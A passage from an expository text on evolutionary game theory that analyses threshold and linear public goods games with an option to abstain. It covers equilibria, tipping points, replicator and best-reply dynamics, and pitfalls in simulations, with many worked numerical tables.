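| 4 | 59% | 88% | 88% | 17.7 |
| 5 | 76% | 100% | 100% | 20.0 |

Average payoffs are highest at the lowest and highest thresholds, but the first column shows that cooperation is less likely to evolve when the threshold is high. De Jaegher suggests estimating this probability by treating every starting rate as equally likely and taking the share that lead to cooperation. This share falls steadily as the threshold rises, from 88% for a threshold of 2 to 24% for a threshold of 5. De Jaegher calls the effect of the threshold ambiguous at low costs because it depends on how one measures cooperation. High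 thresholds do better on every measure only when the cost is high enough to rule out cooperation at the middle thresholds.

The advantage also weakens in large groups. When all 20 members of a group must contribute, with the same cost and benefit, cooperation collapses unless 94% of the population already cooperate.

Spiller and Bolle's experiment gives some reason to think that people manage high thresholds better than this suggests. Their subjects played in groups of four and contributed more often when the threshold was higher. When all four had to contribute, they did so 72% to 97% of the time on average, depending on the version of the game. Risk dominance, a standard theory of how players choose between equilibria, favours the choice that is safer when others are unpredictable. It predicted that nobody would contribute, but the subjects mostly chose the equilibrium that was better for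 everyone.

### Adding the barrel

If every household can choose the barrel, worth 10, and other participants replace those who abstain (ρ = 0), a cooperator does better than an abstainer only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. With a threshold of 4, at least three of the other four members must pay, so the condition is 4f³ − 3f⁴ > 2/3, which holds when f is above 0.709. With a threshold of 2, one other payer is enough, so the condition is 1 − (1 − f)⁴ > 2/3, or f above 0.240. With a threshold of 5, it is f⁴ > 2/3, or f above 0.904.

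These cut-offs, together with the upper roots, give the best choice at each cooperation rate:

| Threshold | Abstain | Contribute | Free-ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.240 | 0.240 to 0.414 | above 0.414 |
| 4 | below 0.709 | 0.709 to 0.876 | above 0.876 |
| 5 | below 0.904 | above 0.904 | never |

Fear that too few others will pay no longer gives anyone a reason to free-ride, because a person who expects little cooperation does better by abstaining. The option to abstain also draws away some people who would otherwise have paid. With a threshold of 4 and a cooperation rate of 65%, for example, paying beats free-riding but abstaining beats both. Greed is still a reason to free-ride, because a person who expects nearly everyone to pay does best by joining and paying nothing.

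The exit changes the set of equilibria as follows:

- Everyone joining and nobody paying is no longer an equilibrium, because the barrel is better than 0.
- The lower root disappears too. Participants there average 3.5 with a threshold of 4, 2.3 with a threshold of 2 and 0 with a threshold of 5, all less than the barrel.
- The upper root survives. Cooperators and free-riders both average 17.7 with a threshold of 4 and 16.5 with a threshold of 2, so nobody wants to leave.
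- With a threshold of 5, everyone contributing survives, since each person gets 20.
- Nobody joining is a new equilibrium, because a person who joined alone could not do better than the barrel.

At the upper root nobody abstains, and the cooperation rate is the same as without the barrel. An exit therefore cannot improve the best equilibrium outcome for identical people. It does raise the worst one from 0 to 10 each, because people who give up on the well can still have a barrel. Mori and colleagues predict more cooperation with an exit because it eliminates the state in which everyone joins and nobody pays. That is correct for groups that form, but the exit does not guarantee that any will.

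The option to abstain has a stronger effect when the threshold is 5. Free-riding then always yields 0, so no sensible person would join in order to free-ride. Anyone who understands this can conclude that those who join will pay, and should then join and pay as well. If left-over players receive the outside payoff, as in Mori and colleagues' experiment, and everyone who joins pays, joining brings 20 in a full group and 10 otherwise, so it is never worse than abstaining. This reasoning fails with a threshold of 4. If people expect the pessimists to have abstained, they may expect more than 87.6% of participants to pay, which makes free-riding attractive. Others can anticipate this and become pessimistic again.

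Before beliefs settle, the option to abstain also raises the share of participants who pay. Mori and colleagues calculate what happens when people hold different beliefs about the cooperation rate and each person chooses the best response to their own belief. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With a threshold of 4, 29% of people would pay if everyone had to join. When people can abstain, 71% do, and 57% of those who join pay. With a threshold of 5, the option to abstain raises the share of participants who pay from 24% to 100%.

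With a threshold of 2, however, the cooperation rate falls from 29% to 23% in the same calculation. Pessimists are often willing to pay when only one other payer is needed, so the exit option removes many cooperators and leaves optimistic free-riders behind. Mori and colleagues found that the exit option raised the cooperation rate for a wide range of belief distributions, but this example shows that it can lower the rate when the threshold is low.

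### When the outside option is too good

The mix of cooperators and free-riders lasts only while its members get more on average than abstainers. With a threshold of 4, participants average 17.7 at the upper root, so the mix would not last if abstainers got 18. Joining would still be worthwhile if everyone contributed, because each person would get 20. But a free-rider among them would get 30, so free-riding would spread.

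When the cooperation rate falls below 0.886, cooperators average less than 18 and do better to leave. Free-riders average more than 18 until the rate falls to 0.880. Contributing is never the best choice, because free-riding is better at any cooperation rate high enough to make joining worthwhile. The only equilibrium left is that nobody joins.

An abstainer with 18 is slightly better off than a participant in the old mix, who had 17.7. The loss is relative to the 20 each that the group could get by cooperating fully, or the average of 22 it could get by assigning four payers. A better barrel can therefore end a project that could still benefit the group, because the gain from the project must also cover the loss from free-riding. *Putting the prisoner's dilemma in context*, a 2004 paper on repeated two-person dilemmas, similarly concludes that outside options must be good enough to matter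 but not so good that everyone chooses to live alone.

A threshold of 5 avoids this problem, because nobody can gain by free-riding. Everyone contributing remains an equilibrium as long as the barrel is worth less than 20. But with a barrel worth 18, contributing beats abstaining only if more than 98.3% of participants cooperate, so if even 2% free-ride, people would do better with barrels.

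## Following the population over time when returns are proportional to contributions

A population may circle around an equilibrium without settling there. The standard example is the optional game with a multiplied pool and no threshold. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) worked out its full dynamics in *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games*, so the game can serve as a baseline for judging what a threshold changes.

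In each round, N randomly chosen people are invited to play, S of them take part, and those who decline are not replaced. Each cooperator contributes 1 to a pool, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all S participants. If m of them cooperated, a free-rider gets rm/S and a cooperator gets rm/S − 1. Abstainers get σ, and so does anyone who is the only participant. The example below uses N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1. Each member of a group of five cooperators then gains 2, five free-riders together get nothing, and an abstainer's payoff of 1 is between the two.

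### The free-rider's advantage

A contribution costs 1 and brings r/S back to the person who made it, whatever the others do. With r = 3, the outcome depends only on how many people turn up:

| Participants S | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own return on a contribution of 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Gain from contributing | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.40 |

In a group of S participants, a free-rider earns 1 − r/S more than a cooperator, so contributing raises a player's own payoff when S is smaller than r. People who must choose before they know S have to average this difference over the possible values of S.

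If a share z of the population abstains, the chance that S − 1 of the other N − 1 invited people take part is

P(S) = [(N − 1)! / ((S − 1)! (N − S)!)] × (1 − z)^(S − 1) × z^(N − S)

The average of 1 − r/S depends on the average of 1/S. Dividing the binomial coefficient C(N−1, S−1) by S gives C(N, S)/N, so the sum over all values of S simplifies to (1 − z^N) / (N(1 − z)).

This sum includes the case S = 1, in which the formula 1 − r/S gives 1 − r. A lone participant gets σ in either role, so free-riding brings no advantage there, and the term (1 − r)z^(N−1) has to come out again. The result is the free-rider's average advantage:

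F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N) × (1 − z^N)/(1 − z)

In the example, F is 0.40 when everyone takes part, 0.06 when 40% abstain and −0.20 when 80% abstain. It crosses zero when 46.1% abstain. At that point a participant is in a pair 21% of the time, a group of four 29% of the time and a full group of five 8% of the time, so the gain from contributing in pairs offsets the losses in the larger groups.

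Neither the cooperation rate nor the outside payoff appears in F, so a person deciding whether to contribute needs to know only how many people are likely to participate.

### How cooperators can come out ahead

Within any mixed group, free-riders still earn exactly 1 more than the cooperators beside them. It may seem impossible for cooperators to do better on average, but Hauert and colleagues give an example with two groups of ten and r = 5:

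| | Cooperators | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: 8 cooperators, 2 free-riders | $3 each | $4 each |
| Group B: 2 cooperators, 8 free-riders | $0 each | $1 each |
| Average over both groups | $2.40 | $1.60 |

Free-riders earn a dollar more than cooperators in each group, but cooperators earn 80 cents more overall because most of them are in the rich group and most free-riders are in the poor one. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

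The example assumes an uneven split between the groups, but small random groups produce one without any sorting, because a cooperator's group always includes at least one contributor. Suppose people meet in pairs, r = 3 and half of the participants cooperate. A cooperator gets 2 with another cooperator and 0.5 with a free-rider, an average of 1.25. A free-rider gets 1.5 with a cooperator and 0 with another free-rider, an average of 0.75. One's own contribution is half of the largest possible pool in a pair but only a fifth in a group of five, where the effect is too weak to make up for the cost of contributing.

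### Why there is only one balance point

The game needs at least two players, so a player can gain by contributing only if r is greater than 2. For any such r below N, F crosses zero exactly once. Hauert and colleagues prove this from the curvature of (1 − z)F(z), and the sign-change rule that Peña and colleagues applied to step goods gives the same result. For turnouts of one to five, the gains from contributing are 0, 0.50, 0, −0.25 and −0.40, which change sign once, so F has one root.

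The other condition for an equilibrium is that participants do as well as abstainers. Each contribution of 1 adds r − 1 to the group's total wealth, so the average payoff of participants who find at least one partner is (r − 1)f, where f is the cooperation rate. This equals the abstainers' payoff σ when f = σ/(r − 1), which is one half in the example.

The two conditions determine the only equilibrium in which all three strategies are present. The 53.9% who take part split evenly, so cooperators and free-riders each make up 27% of the population and abstainers make up 46%. Everyone abstaining is also an equilibrium, though a weak one, because a player who joins alone loses nothing.

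### Why the population goes in circles

Under the replicator dynamics, the state of the population is easiest to follow through f and z:

- change in f = −f(1 − f) × F(z)
- change in z = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)) × [σ − (r − 1)f]

The factors in front are positive, so they affect only how fast the two variables change. The cooperation rate rises when more than 46% of people abstain and falls when fewer do. The share of abstainers rises when less than half of the participants cooperate and falls when more than half do.

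Suppose most people take part and most participants cooperate. Groups are large, so free-riders do better than cooperators and the cooperation rate falls. While it is still above one half, joining remains attractive and more people take part. Once it drops below one half, participants start to leave. The cooperation rate keeps falling until 46% of people abstain, and then it begins to recover because many groups are now small. The share of abstainers keeps growing until the cooperation rate is back above one half. After that, people return to the game, groups grow and the cycle starts again.

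This argument shows that the population circles, but it could still spiral inwards or outwards. To rule that out, Hauert and colleagues divide both equations by f(1 − f)z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)), which changes how fast the population moves along its path but not the path itself. The change in f then depends on z alone, and the change in z on f alone. For any pair of equations like this, there is a quantity that stays constant along each path, and physicists call the system Hamiltonian. Here the quantity is

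H = K(z) + σ log f + (r − 1 − σ) log(1 − f)

where K(z) is the function whose slope is F(z) / [z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))].

H can be pictured as the height of a single hill on a map with coordinates f and z. The summit is the equilibrium, and the ground drops without limit towards all four edges of the map. Since H cannot change, the population moves along a contour line. Every contour line is a closed loop, so the population repeatedly returns to exactly where it started.

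The size of the loop depends on the starting point:

| Starting shares (cooperators, free-riders, abstainers) | Range of abstainers | Range of the cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, 27%, 46% | stays at 46% | stays at 50% |
| one third each | 33% to 59% | 41% to 59% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1% to 98% | 7% to 93% |

A population that begins with 80% cooperators thus goes through a phase in which almost nobody takes part. That phase is also the slowest, because when 99% abstain, a cooperator finds a partner only 4% of the time and otherwise earns the same as an abstainer. Topaz (2025) notes in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* that a rare cooperator's growth rate is exactly zero in the limit where everyone abstains. Newcomers have an advantage at the other two corners of the cycle, where a free-rider among cooperators earns 0.40 more than they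 do, and an abstainer among free-riders earns 1 more. Populations on wide loops therefore spend most of their time with nearly everybody abstaining.

Something similar may happen in nature. Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues (2016) showed in *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity* that a "loner" strain can sustain cooperation among bacteria in well-mixed communities, where cooperators are most exposed to exploitation.

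### When the pool grows too little

If r is 2 or less, a contribution never returns more to the contributor than it costs, even in a pair. With N = 5, r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, for example, a contributor in a pair gets back only 90 cents of each dollar. The share of participants who contribute falls however many people take part. Once it drops below 62.5% (0.5/0.8), participants earn less on average than abstainers, and eventually everyone abstains.

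The population can also leave that state. If a few people start to take part again and more than 62.5% of them cooperate, they earn more than the abstainers, and others copy them. Participation rises for a while, then free-riders take over and the population goes back to abstaining. Hauert and colleagues describe short bursts of cooperation between long periods without any. Each burst needs an outside disturbance to start it, unlike the cycles for r above 2, which continue on their own.

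### A more productive pool lowers the cooperation rate

The equilibrium cooperation rate is σ/(r − 1), so it falls as r rises. With N = 5 and σ = 1, the equilibrium changes as follows:

| Multiplier r | Cooperation rate | Cooperators | Free-riders | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 83% | 14% | 3% | 83% |
| 2.5 | 67% | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| 3 | 50% | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| 4 | 33% | 27% | 53% | 20% |
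| 4.5 | 29% | 26% | 64% | 10% |

People join as long as participants earn more than σ on average. When the pool is more productive, a smaller proportion of cooperators among participants is enough to keep average earnings at that level, so the game can support more free-riders. But Hauert (2003) notes in *Volunteering in Public Goods games* that the share of cooperators in the whole population first rises with r, because more people take part, and then falls. In the example it peaks at 27%, when r is about 3.3.

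Raising the outside payoff σ from 1 to 1.5 instead increases the cooperation rate among participants from 50% to 75%, because people will no longer stay in groups with so many free-riders. Abstainers still make up 46% of the population, since σ does not appear in F, so the share of cooperators rises from 27% to 40%. In the multiplied pool, the mixed equilibrium survives for any σ below r − 1, whereas in the well game a barrel worth 18 ended cooperation even though a successful cooperator got 20.

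Inviting more people lowers turnout but doesn't change the cooperation rate. With N = 10, 76% of people abstain, compared with 46% at the smaller N. The average participant is in a group of about 3.2 either way, because people leave until groups are small enough for contributing to break even.

### Nobody does better than the abstainers

Everyone earns σ at the equilibrium, and each strategy also earns σ on average over a cycle. Each strategy's share returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so its growth rate averages zero. Under the replicator dynamics, the growth rate is the strategy's payoff minus the population average. All three strategies must therefore have the same average payoff over the cycle, which is σ because abstainers always get σ.

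In the example, people average 1 in the long run, although each would get 2 if everyone cooperated. That is better than in the compulsory game, where everyone ends up free-riding and gets nothing, but no better than if the pool had never existed. This is why the title of the 2002 paper refers to the Red Queen, the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Making the pool more productive does not help, because more free-riders join until the gain is gone.

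The average cooperation rate over a cycle is also σ/(r − 1) for every starting point. The average number of participants depends on the starting point, because populations on wider loops spend longer with almost everyone abstaining. In their short account of the model, Hauert and colleagues write that the average shares equal the equilibrium shares, but in their longer analysis they establish this only for the ratio of cooperators to free-riders.

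### How the learning rule matters

The equilibrium depends only on payoffs, so it is in the same place however people learn. Whether a population reaches it depends on the learning rule. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, compare three rules for the same game:

- With the replicator dynamics, the population moves in closed loops.
- With "imitate the better", people always copy a more successful person, however small the difference. Depending on N, r and σ, the population may circle the equilibrium, approach it or move away from it.
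- With the best-reply dynamics, in which people know which strategy currently pays best, the population overshoots by less and less and settles at the equilibrium.

Best reply does not lead there directly from every starting point. In the example, if at most a third of participants cooperate, abstaining is the best choice at any turnout. Even in a pair, the most favourable case, a cooperator averages 0.5 + 1.5f, which exceeds the payoff of 1 from abstaining only if f is above one third. Everyone who reconsiders then leaves the game, and since cooperators and free-riders leave in equal proportion, the cooperation rate does not recover. The population moves to full abstention and stays there until a few new cooperators happen to appear.

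Knowing more about the population thus removes the cycles but does not raise anyone's payoff, because people still earn σ in the state where they settle. A settled population permanently has 27% cooperators, whereas a cycling one may have long periods with hardly any.

The closed loops are fragile. Hauert and colleagues call the dynamics highly degenerate, meaning that they depend on an exact balance that most small changes to the model would upset. Chance events in a finite population are enough to upset it. Cycling that doesn't follow exact closed loops is more robust. In simulations with the "imitate the better" rule, the oscillations persisted when people made occasional mistakes and when σ, r and N varied at random.

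People may also copy only those close to them. Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, divide the population into two communities whose members play the game together but compare payoffs only within their own community. Each strategy earns the same payoff in both communities, so the ratio of any two strategies changes at the same proportional rate in both. If one community starts with four times as many cooperators per free-rider as the other, it will always have four times as many.

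This permanent difference can damp the oscillations. In one simulation, with seven people invited and r = 4, the larger community starts with 20% cooperators, 14% free-riders and 66% abstainers, and the smaller one with 55%, 10% and 35%. Both spiral inwards to fixed shares. In another simulation, the smaller community starts with 80% free-riders, and the oscillations grow until the population swings between states in which nearly everyone uses the same strategy. The researchers conclude that copying within groups stabilises cooperation if no group starts out dominated by one strategy. It does not increase cooperation, because the overall shares at the fixed point are the same as in the original model.

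### Abstainers who help or harm the others

The abstainers in this game are content with what they have and neither add to the pool nor damage it. Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto (2024) argue in *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* that much of the original result depends on this assumption. In their example, two villages share a bridge, and people who cross the river in their own boats might still help to maintain the bridge, or might damage it.

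Khatun and colleagues describe abstainers with two numbers. An abstainer gains α by staying out, which corresponds to σ but can be negative. Each abstainer also adds β to the pool, or takes from it if β is negative. With m cooperators among S participants, a free-rider gets [rm + β(N − S)]/S and a cooperator gets 1 less. Both α and β range from −1 to 1, with N = 5 and r = 3 as before. Setting β to zero and α above zero gives the original game.

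Cooperation lasts only if α is positive and β is zero or positive. If α is negative and abstainers do no harm, free-riders never have a reason to leave, so the cycle stops before abstainers replace them. This happens in the well game with a negative outside payoff.

Abstainers who help the pool turn the endless cycle into a stable mix of all three strategies, because the amount they give each participant rises as participants leave, which draws people back before too many have left. But their help also makes it easier to get by without contributing. When α is 0.5, the equilibrium cooperation rate falls from 25% if abstainers give nothing to the pool to 16% if β is 0.2. Cooperators therefore do best when abstainers earn a lot and give nothing.

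If abstainers help too much, cooperation disappears. Without cooperators, free-riders benefit only from what abstainers give them, and the two strategies settle at a mix in which α/(α + β) of the population abstains. Abstainers give the same to cooperators and free-riders, so cooperators still do better than free-riders only when more than 46% of people abstain. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.9, only 31% abstain, so cooperators cannot return. Khatun and colleagues summarise the condition for their return as α greater than β, although with these values of N and r, α needs to be only about 0.86 times β.

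Harmful abstainers also end cooperation in their model, even when abstaining is profitable. The population moves to a state where everyone abstains, and a few cooperators cannot revive the game. This result depends on how the model treats lone participants, who get the outside payoff but, in the formula for average payoffs, also bear the total harm of 4β done by all four abstainers. When nearly everyone abstains, nearly every participant is alone, so this term determines whether cooperators can return.

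If people who turned up alone got the outside payoff, as in the original game, the relevant comparison would be between abstainers and pairs of cooperators. With α at 0.5 and β at −0.2, each of two cooperators would get 1.7, well above the abstainer's 0.5, so cooperation could start again. The loops would widen over time, though, with longer and longer periods of abstention between bursts of cooperation. The objection is therefore strongest for abstainers who lose by staying out or who give a great deal to the pool, and weaker for those who damage it mildly.

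Khatun and colleagues also let people switch strategies at random. When switching is very rare, the results are the same as above. At a rate of 1%, cooperation survives in a slightly larger range of cases, including some where abstainers do a little harm, but never when abstaining has a negative payoff.

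## Following the population over time when there is a threshold

With a threshold, the endless cycle of the linear game disappears. In the end, either everyone abstains or nobody does, usually depending on the starting shares of cooperators, free-riders and abstainers. Published analyses cover games similar to the well game but not the well game itself, so the equations here are derived from its payoffs.

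### When other participants fill the empty places

Start with an absentee weight of 0, so that every group has five participants. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of cooperators to free-riders grows at the difference between their two payoffs, b × P(q − 1) − c. Written in terms of the cooperation rate f and the share of abstainers z, the dynamics are:

- change in f = f(1 − f) × [b × P(q − 1) − c]
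- change in z = z(1 − z) × [σ − (b × S − c × f)]

S is the chance that a group of five reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 4, it equals 5f⁴(1 − f) + f⁵. A participant's average payoff is b × S − c × f, since a participant gains b if the group succeeds and pays c with probability f.

Hauert and colleagues introduced this change of variables for the linear game, and *Large-time asymptotics of a public goods game model with diffusion* (2018) uses it for a population spread out in space. In both, the change in f depends on z. In the well game, z drops out of the first equation because somebody else takes an abstainer's place and a contribution is as likely to be decisive as before. Mori and colleagues likewise observe that abstainers do not ease the dilemma in a threshold game. The first equation then becomes the one that De Jaegher, and also Károlyi and Scheuring, use for threshold games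 without an exit, so the barrel does not affect whether f rises or falls.

With a threshold of 4, f has a tipping point at 0.586. As in the compulsory game, f falls from any start below that value and moves to 0.876 from any start above it. Below 0.586, participants earn less than 3.5 on average, so they keep switching to abstaining until no participants remain. At 0.876 they earn 17.7 on average, and the abstainers eventually disappear.

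Participation does not always grow from the start, though. Participants average more than 10 only when f is above 0.722. Between 0.586 and 0.722 the cooperation rate is rising while people are still leaving, and a population that begins close to the tipping point can almost empty out before it recovers. Dividing one equation by the other gives the path, and the next table follows four populations that each start with half their members abstaining:

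| Starting cooperation rate | Highest share of abstainers on the way |
|---|---|
| 59% | 94% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 65% | 58% |
| 70% | 51% |

All four populations end with no abstainers and a cooperation rate of 88%. Someone who observed the first population at its low point, when only 6% of people were taking part, might well conclude that the project was dying.

### Copying others and working out the best reply

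The recovery depends on how people learn. At a cooperation rate of 65%, a cooperator earns 6.9 on average, a free-rider 5.4 and an abstainer 10. People who copy more successful neighbours stop cooperating or free-riding, but free-riders leave faster because they earn less, so the cooperation rate among the remaining participants rises.

People who work out the best reply behave differently. At a cooperation rate of 65%, the best reply is the barrel, so everyone who reconsiders leaves, whatever their role. Cooperators and free-riders leave in equal proportion, so the rate stays at 65% until everyone has left. Contributing becomes the best reply only above 70.9%, so that is the tipping point for best-repliers.

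| Threshold | Tipping point with copying | With copying, participation grows at once above | Tipping point with best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 28% | 24% |
| 4 | 59% | 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 76% | 91% | 90% |

In the linear game, best-repliers settled at the balance point that imitators circled. In the threshold game, best-replying makes cooperation harder to reach than imitation does, at every threshold in the table. The option to abstain leaves the tipping point for imitators where it was in the compulsory game, but raises it for best-repliers.

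### Why the cycle is gone

When other participants fill the empty places, the cooperation rate f moves in one direction until it reaches a resting value, so the population cannot cycle.

The population cannot follow a closed loop at any absentee weight if the barrel is worth 10, or almost any other amount. A closed loop in a two-dimensional system must surround a rest point, which here would be a state where all three strategies are present and earn the same. In the well game, all payoffs depend on the effective cooperation rate, and cooperators and free-riders earn the same at only two values of it. Both earn about 3.54 at one value and about 17.67 at the other (again with a threshold of 4). All three strategies could therefore earn the same only if the barrel were worth exactly one of those amounts.

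Takesue (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in a three-strategy game combining snowdrift and stag hunt*, found the same thing in a two-person game. His third strategy is an "individual solution", which protects only the person who adopts it, such as moving away from a place threatened by climate change. It pays that person a fixed amount whatever the partner does, so it corresponds to a barrel with an absentee weight of 1. All three strategies can coexist only if the benefit and the costs satisfy an exact equation, and Takesue sets this case aside as empirically irrelevant.

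A high cost removes the cooperative outcome as well as the cycle. If a payment costs 13, f falls from every starting point, as it does without an exit, and everyone ends up with a barrel. A few newcomers who nearly all pay can still set off a burst of participation, because they earn close to 17 on average, but free-riders then spread among them and participation collapses again. Linear pools with a multiplier of 2 or less produce the same short bursts. Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, analysed a two-person counterpart where providing the good alone costs more than it is worth. In a well-mixed population, the only stable state was everybody adopting the individual solution.

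The closest model with larger groups is in *The Increased Risk of Joint Venture Promotes Social Cooperation* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2013). It keeps the multiplied pool and the abstainers of the linear game, but the pool pays out only if the group succeeds, which becomes more likely as the share of cooperators among participants rises. In one version, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, which approximates a threshold. Wu, Fu and colleagues tried four starting populations with a moderately productive pool. Three ended in a mix of cooperators and free-riders, and the fourth, which began with an overwhelming majority of free-riders, ended with everyone abstaining.

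That agrees with the well game, but their populations can oscillate on the way. The model of Wu and colleagues does have a three-way rest point, but it is unstable, and populations swing around it more and more widely until they leave. The difference arises because nobody replaces an abstainer in their game and the participants divide the return, so payoffs depend on how many people take part as well as on how many contribute. Two cooperators alone also count as a fully cooperative group there, whereas two households cannot dig a well that needs four. Abstainers in their model can therefore sometimes lead a population from free-riding back to cooperation.

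### When the places stay empty

With an absentee weight of 1, payoffs depend on x, the share of cooperators in the whole population, instead of f, and the tipping point becomes a line. If nobody abstains, cooperators must still make up at least 58.6% of the population. If nobody free-rides, the minimum is 70.9%, because a cooperator then has to earn more than an abstainer, rather than more than the 0 a free-rider gets when the group fails. For other mixtures, the minimum lies between these two values. Everyone abstaining is now properly stable, since a few newcomers always do worse than abstainers, even if they all cooperate.

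The next table shows how one population changes under each assumption. It uses the round-by-round rule from the two-person well, with a base income of 10 and a threshold of 4. The population starts with 50% cooperators, 10% free-riders and 40% abstainers.

| Round | Places filled: cooperators / free-riders / abstainers | Places empty: cooperators / free-riders / abstainers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 10% / 40% | 50% / 10% / 40% |
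| 1 | 55% / 10% / 34% | 34% / 9% / 58% |
| 2 | 61% / 11% / 28% | 9% / 7% / 85% |
| 5 | 74% / 12% / 14% | 0% / 1% / 99% |
| 10 | 84% / 12% / 3% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

The collapse is much faster than the recovery. In the right-hand column, cooperators lose their money from the first round, and most of them are gone after two rounds.

The option to abstain can also ruin a project that would have survived free-riding. Suppose that 60% of a fixed village pay for a dam under the same payoffs. If the other 40% free-ride, cooperators average 4.3 and free-riders 3.9, so cooperation slowly climbs to 88%. Now suppose that half of the 40% protect their own houses instead, for a payoff of 10. The chance of a dam is initially the same, but abstainers earn more than the other villagers, who start to copy them. As cooperators become abstainers, the dam fails more often, until nobody pays for it. If replacements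 had filled the abstainers' places, the cooperation rate would have started at 75% and the project would have survived. This mechanism explains the harm that Gross and De Dreu attributed to individual solutions, and it requires both a fixed village and a high payoff from abstaining.

Even a small absentee weight matters when few people take part. If nobody free-rides, joining is worthwhile only if at least 20% of the population cooperates for an absentee weight of 0.1, 55% for 0.5 and 71% for 1. With a weight of exactly 0, there is no minimum share.

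### Why a few cooperators cannot restart the project

EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of evolutionary simulations, classifies the state in which everyone abstains in the linear game as a saddle point, meaning that populations approach it and then leave. Two participants are enough to restart the game, because in a pair a contributor gets back more from their own contribution than they put in. Cooperators therefore gain on free-riders whatever the mix of newcomers.

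Even in a population of abstainers, the first cooperator has no advantage, and *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) points out that it is as likely to disappear as to be copied. In the linear game, cooperators gain an advantage once there is a second one. If the public good is a well that needs four payments, a second or third cooperator makes no difference.

Suppose that 1% of a population cooperates, everyone else abstains, and their places stay empty. The chance that at least three of a cooperator's four fellow members pay is about four in a million. He gives up a barrel worth 10, pays 10 and gets practically nothing back. Raising the value of the well from 30 to 300 would lower the tipping point without free-riders from 71% to 28%, but a lone payer would still lose his 10.

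Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, proved a similar result for a game without abstainers. Some cooperators pay extra for a shared protection against disaster, which works only if enough of them do so. When almost everyone free-rides, making the protection more effective does nothing for a rare protector, but it can create a stable state in which protectors are already common. A population may therefore be able to keep a protection that it could never have established. In some cases three stable outcomes coexist, and which one the population reaches depends on its starting state.

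When other participants fill the empty places, the result depends on who the newcomers are, because they play only with one another. Suppose a trickle of newcomers, half of them cooperators, enters a population of abstainers. With a threshold of 2, their cooperation rate is above the tipping point and participation grows. With a threshold of 4 or 5, it is below the tipping point and the newcomers stop participating. The newcomers can play only if at least five of them are present at the same time, enough to fill a group.

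With a threshold of 1, a household that pays for the well alone gets 20 for certain, which is always better than the barrel. A single cooperator can therefore invade a population of abstainers at any absentee weight. The abstainers die out, and the population settles with 24% of households paying. Li and colleagues exclude a quorum of one from their model because a single protector could then activate the protection.

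However, the outside option can remain stable even when one person could provide the whole benefit alone. To make it unstable, a lone contributor must also do better than someone who takes the outside option. In the well game he does, getting 20 instead of 10. In Takesue's 2024 game, providing the benefit alone costs twice as much as sharing the work and more than the individual solution, so everyone adopting the individual solution is always stable.

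### What the participants earn

With a threshold, cooperators and free-riders can coexist in a mix that earns a higher payoff than abstaining. In the linear game, nobody does better than an abstainer in the long run. To address this limitation, *Benefits of tolerance in public goods games* (2015) adds a fourth strategy, which cooperates when free-riders are few and otherwise abstains.

The threshold game has no such limit, because newcomers do not spoil the project. With places filled, joining does not affect the direction of f, so people keep switching from abstaining to participating until no abstainers are left, and the participants keep their gain. The drawback is that a population on the wrong side of the tipping point keeps abstaining, whereas in the linear game participation always recovers.

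The mix of cooperators and free-riders also needs these extra earnings to survive. *Evolutionary snowdrift game with loners*, by Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, studies two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift that either could clear alone. If either driver opts out, both get the same outside payoff. In simulations of 10,000 players, any of whom could meet any other, abstainers either died out or took over. With an outside payoff of 0.5 and a cost ratio of 0.7, the mix earns 0.51 and survives. At a cost ratio of 0.8, it earns 0.36 and abstainers take over.

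The same rule holds in Takesue's 2024 model. With a benefit of 3.6, a shared cost of 1 and an individual solution that costs 1.6, the mix gives a payoff of 2.2, compared with 2.0 for the individual solution, and it is stable. If the benefit is 3 and the individual solution costs 1.2, the mix gives 1.5, compared with 1.8, and the population abandons the mix. In the first case, the state in which everybody adopts the individual solution is also stable.

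### How a simulation goes wrong

Many simulations, including the one by Zhong and colleagues, begin with a third of the population in each role. In the well game, this means a cooperation rate of 50%. With places filled, the run then ends in cooperation for a threshold of 2 and in full abstention for thresholds of 4 and 5. Thresholds of 4 and 5 have better cooperative outcomes than a threshold of 2, but a modeller who tried only this start could report that high thresholds destroy cooperation. Running the simulation from many starting cooperation rates would reveal this mistake, because the result jumps at the tipping point instead of changing gradually.

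Another easy mistake is to use x where the formula needs f, which leaves places empty. To test for this, one can start several runs with the same cooperation rate and different shares of abstainers. If places are filled, f must follow exactly the same path in every run. If more abstainers make f fall, the program is counting them as members of the group.

Changing the rule for groups that are too small can reverse the result. In the round-by-round table, the population with empty places collapsed. If groups with fewer than four people instead disband and their members each get 10, participation from the same start slips from 60% to 59% in the first two rounds, while the free-riders lose ground, and then grows until nobody abstains. The rule also changes what happens when almost everyone has left. The only groups that matter then have exactly four participants, so a single free-rider makes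 the project fail. Cooperators gain on free-riders if more than 69% of the newcomers cooperate, so newcomers can restart the project if enough of them cooperate. This was impossible when small groups went ahead and lost their money.

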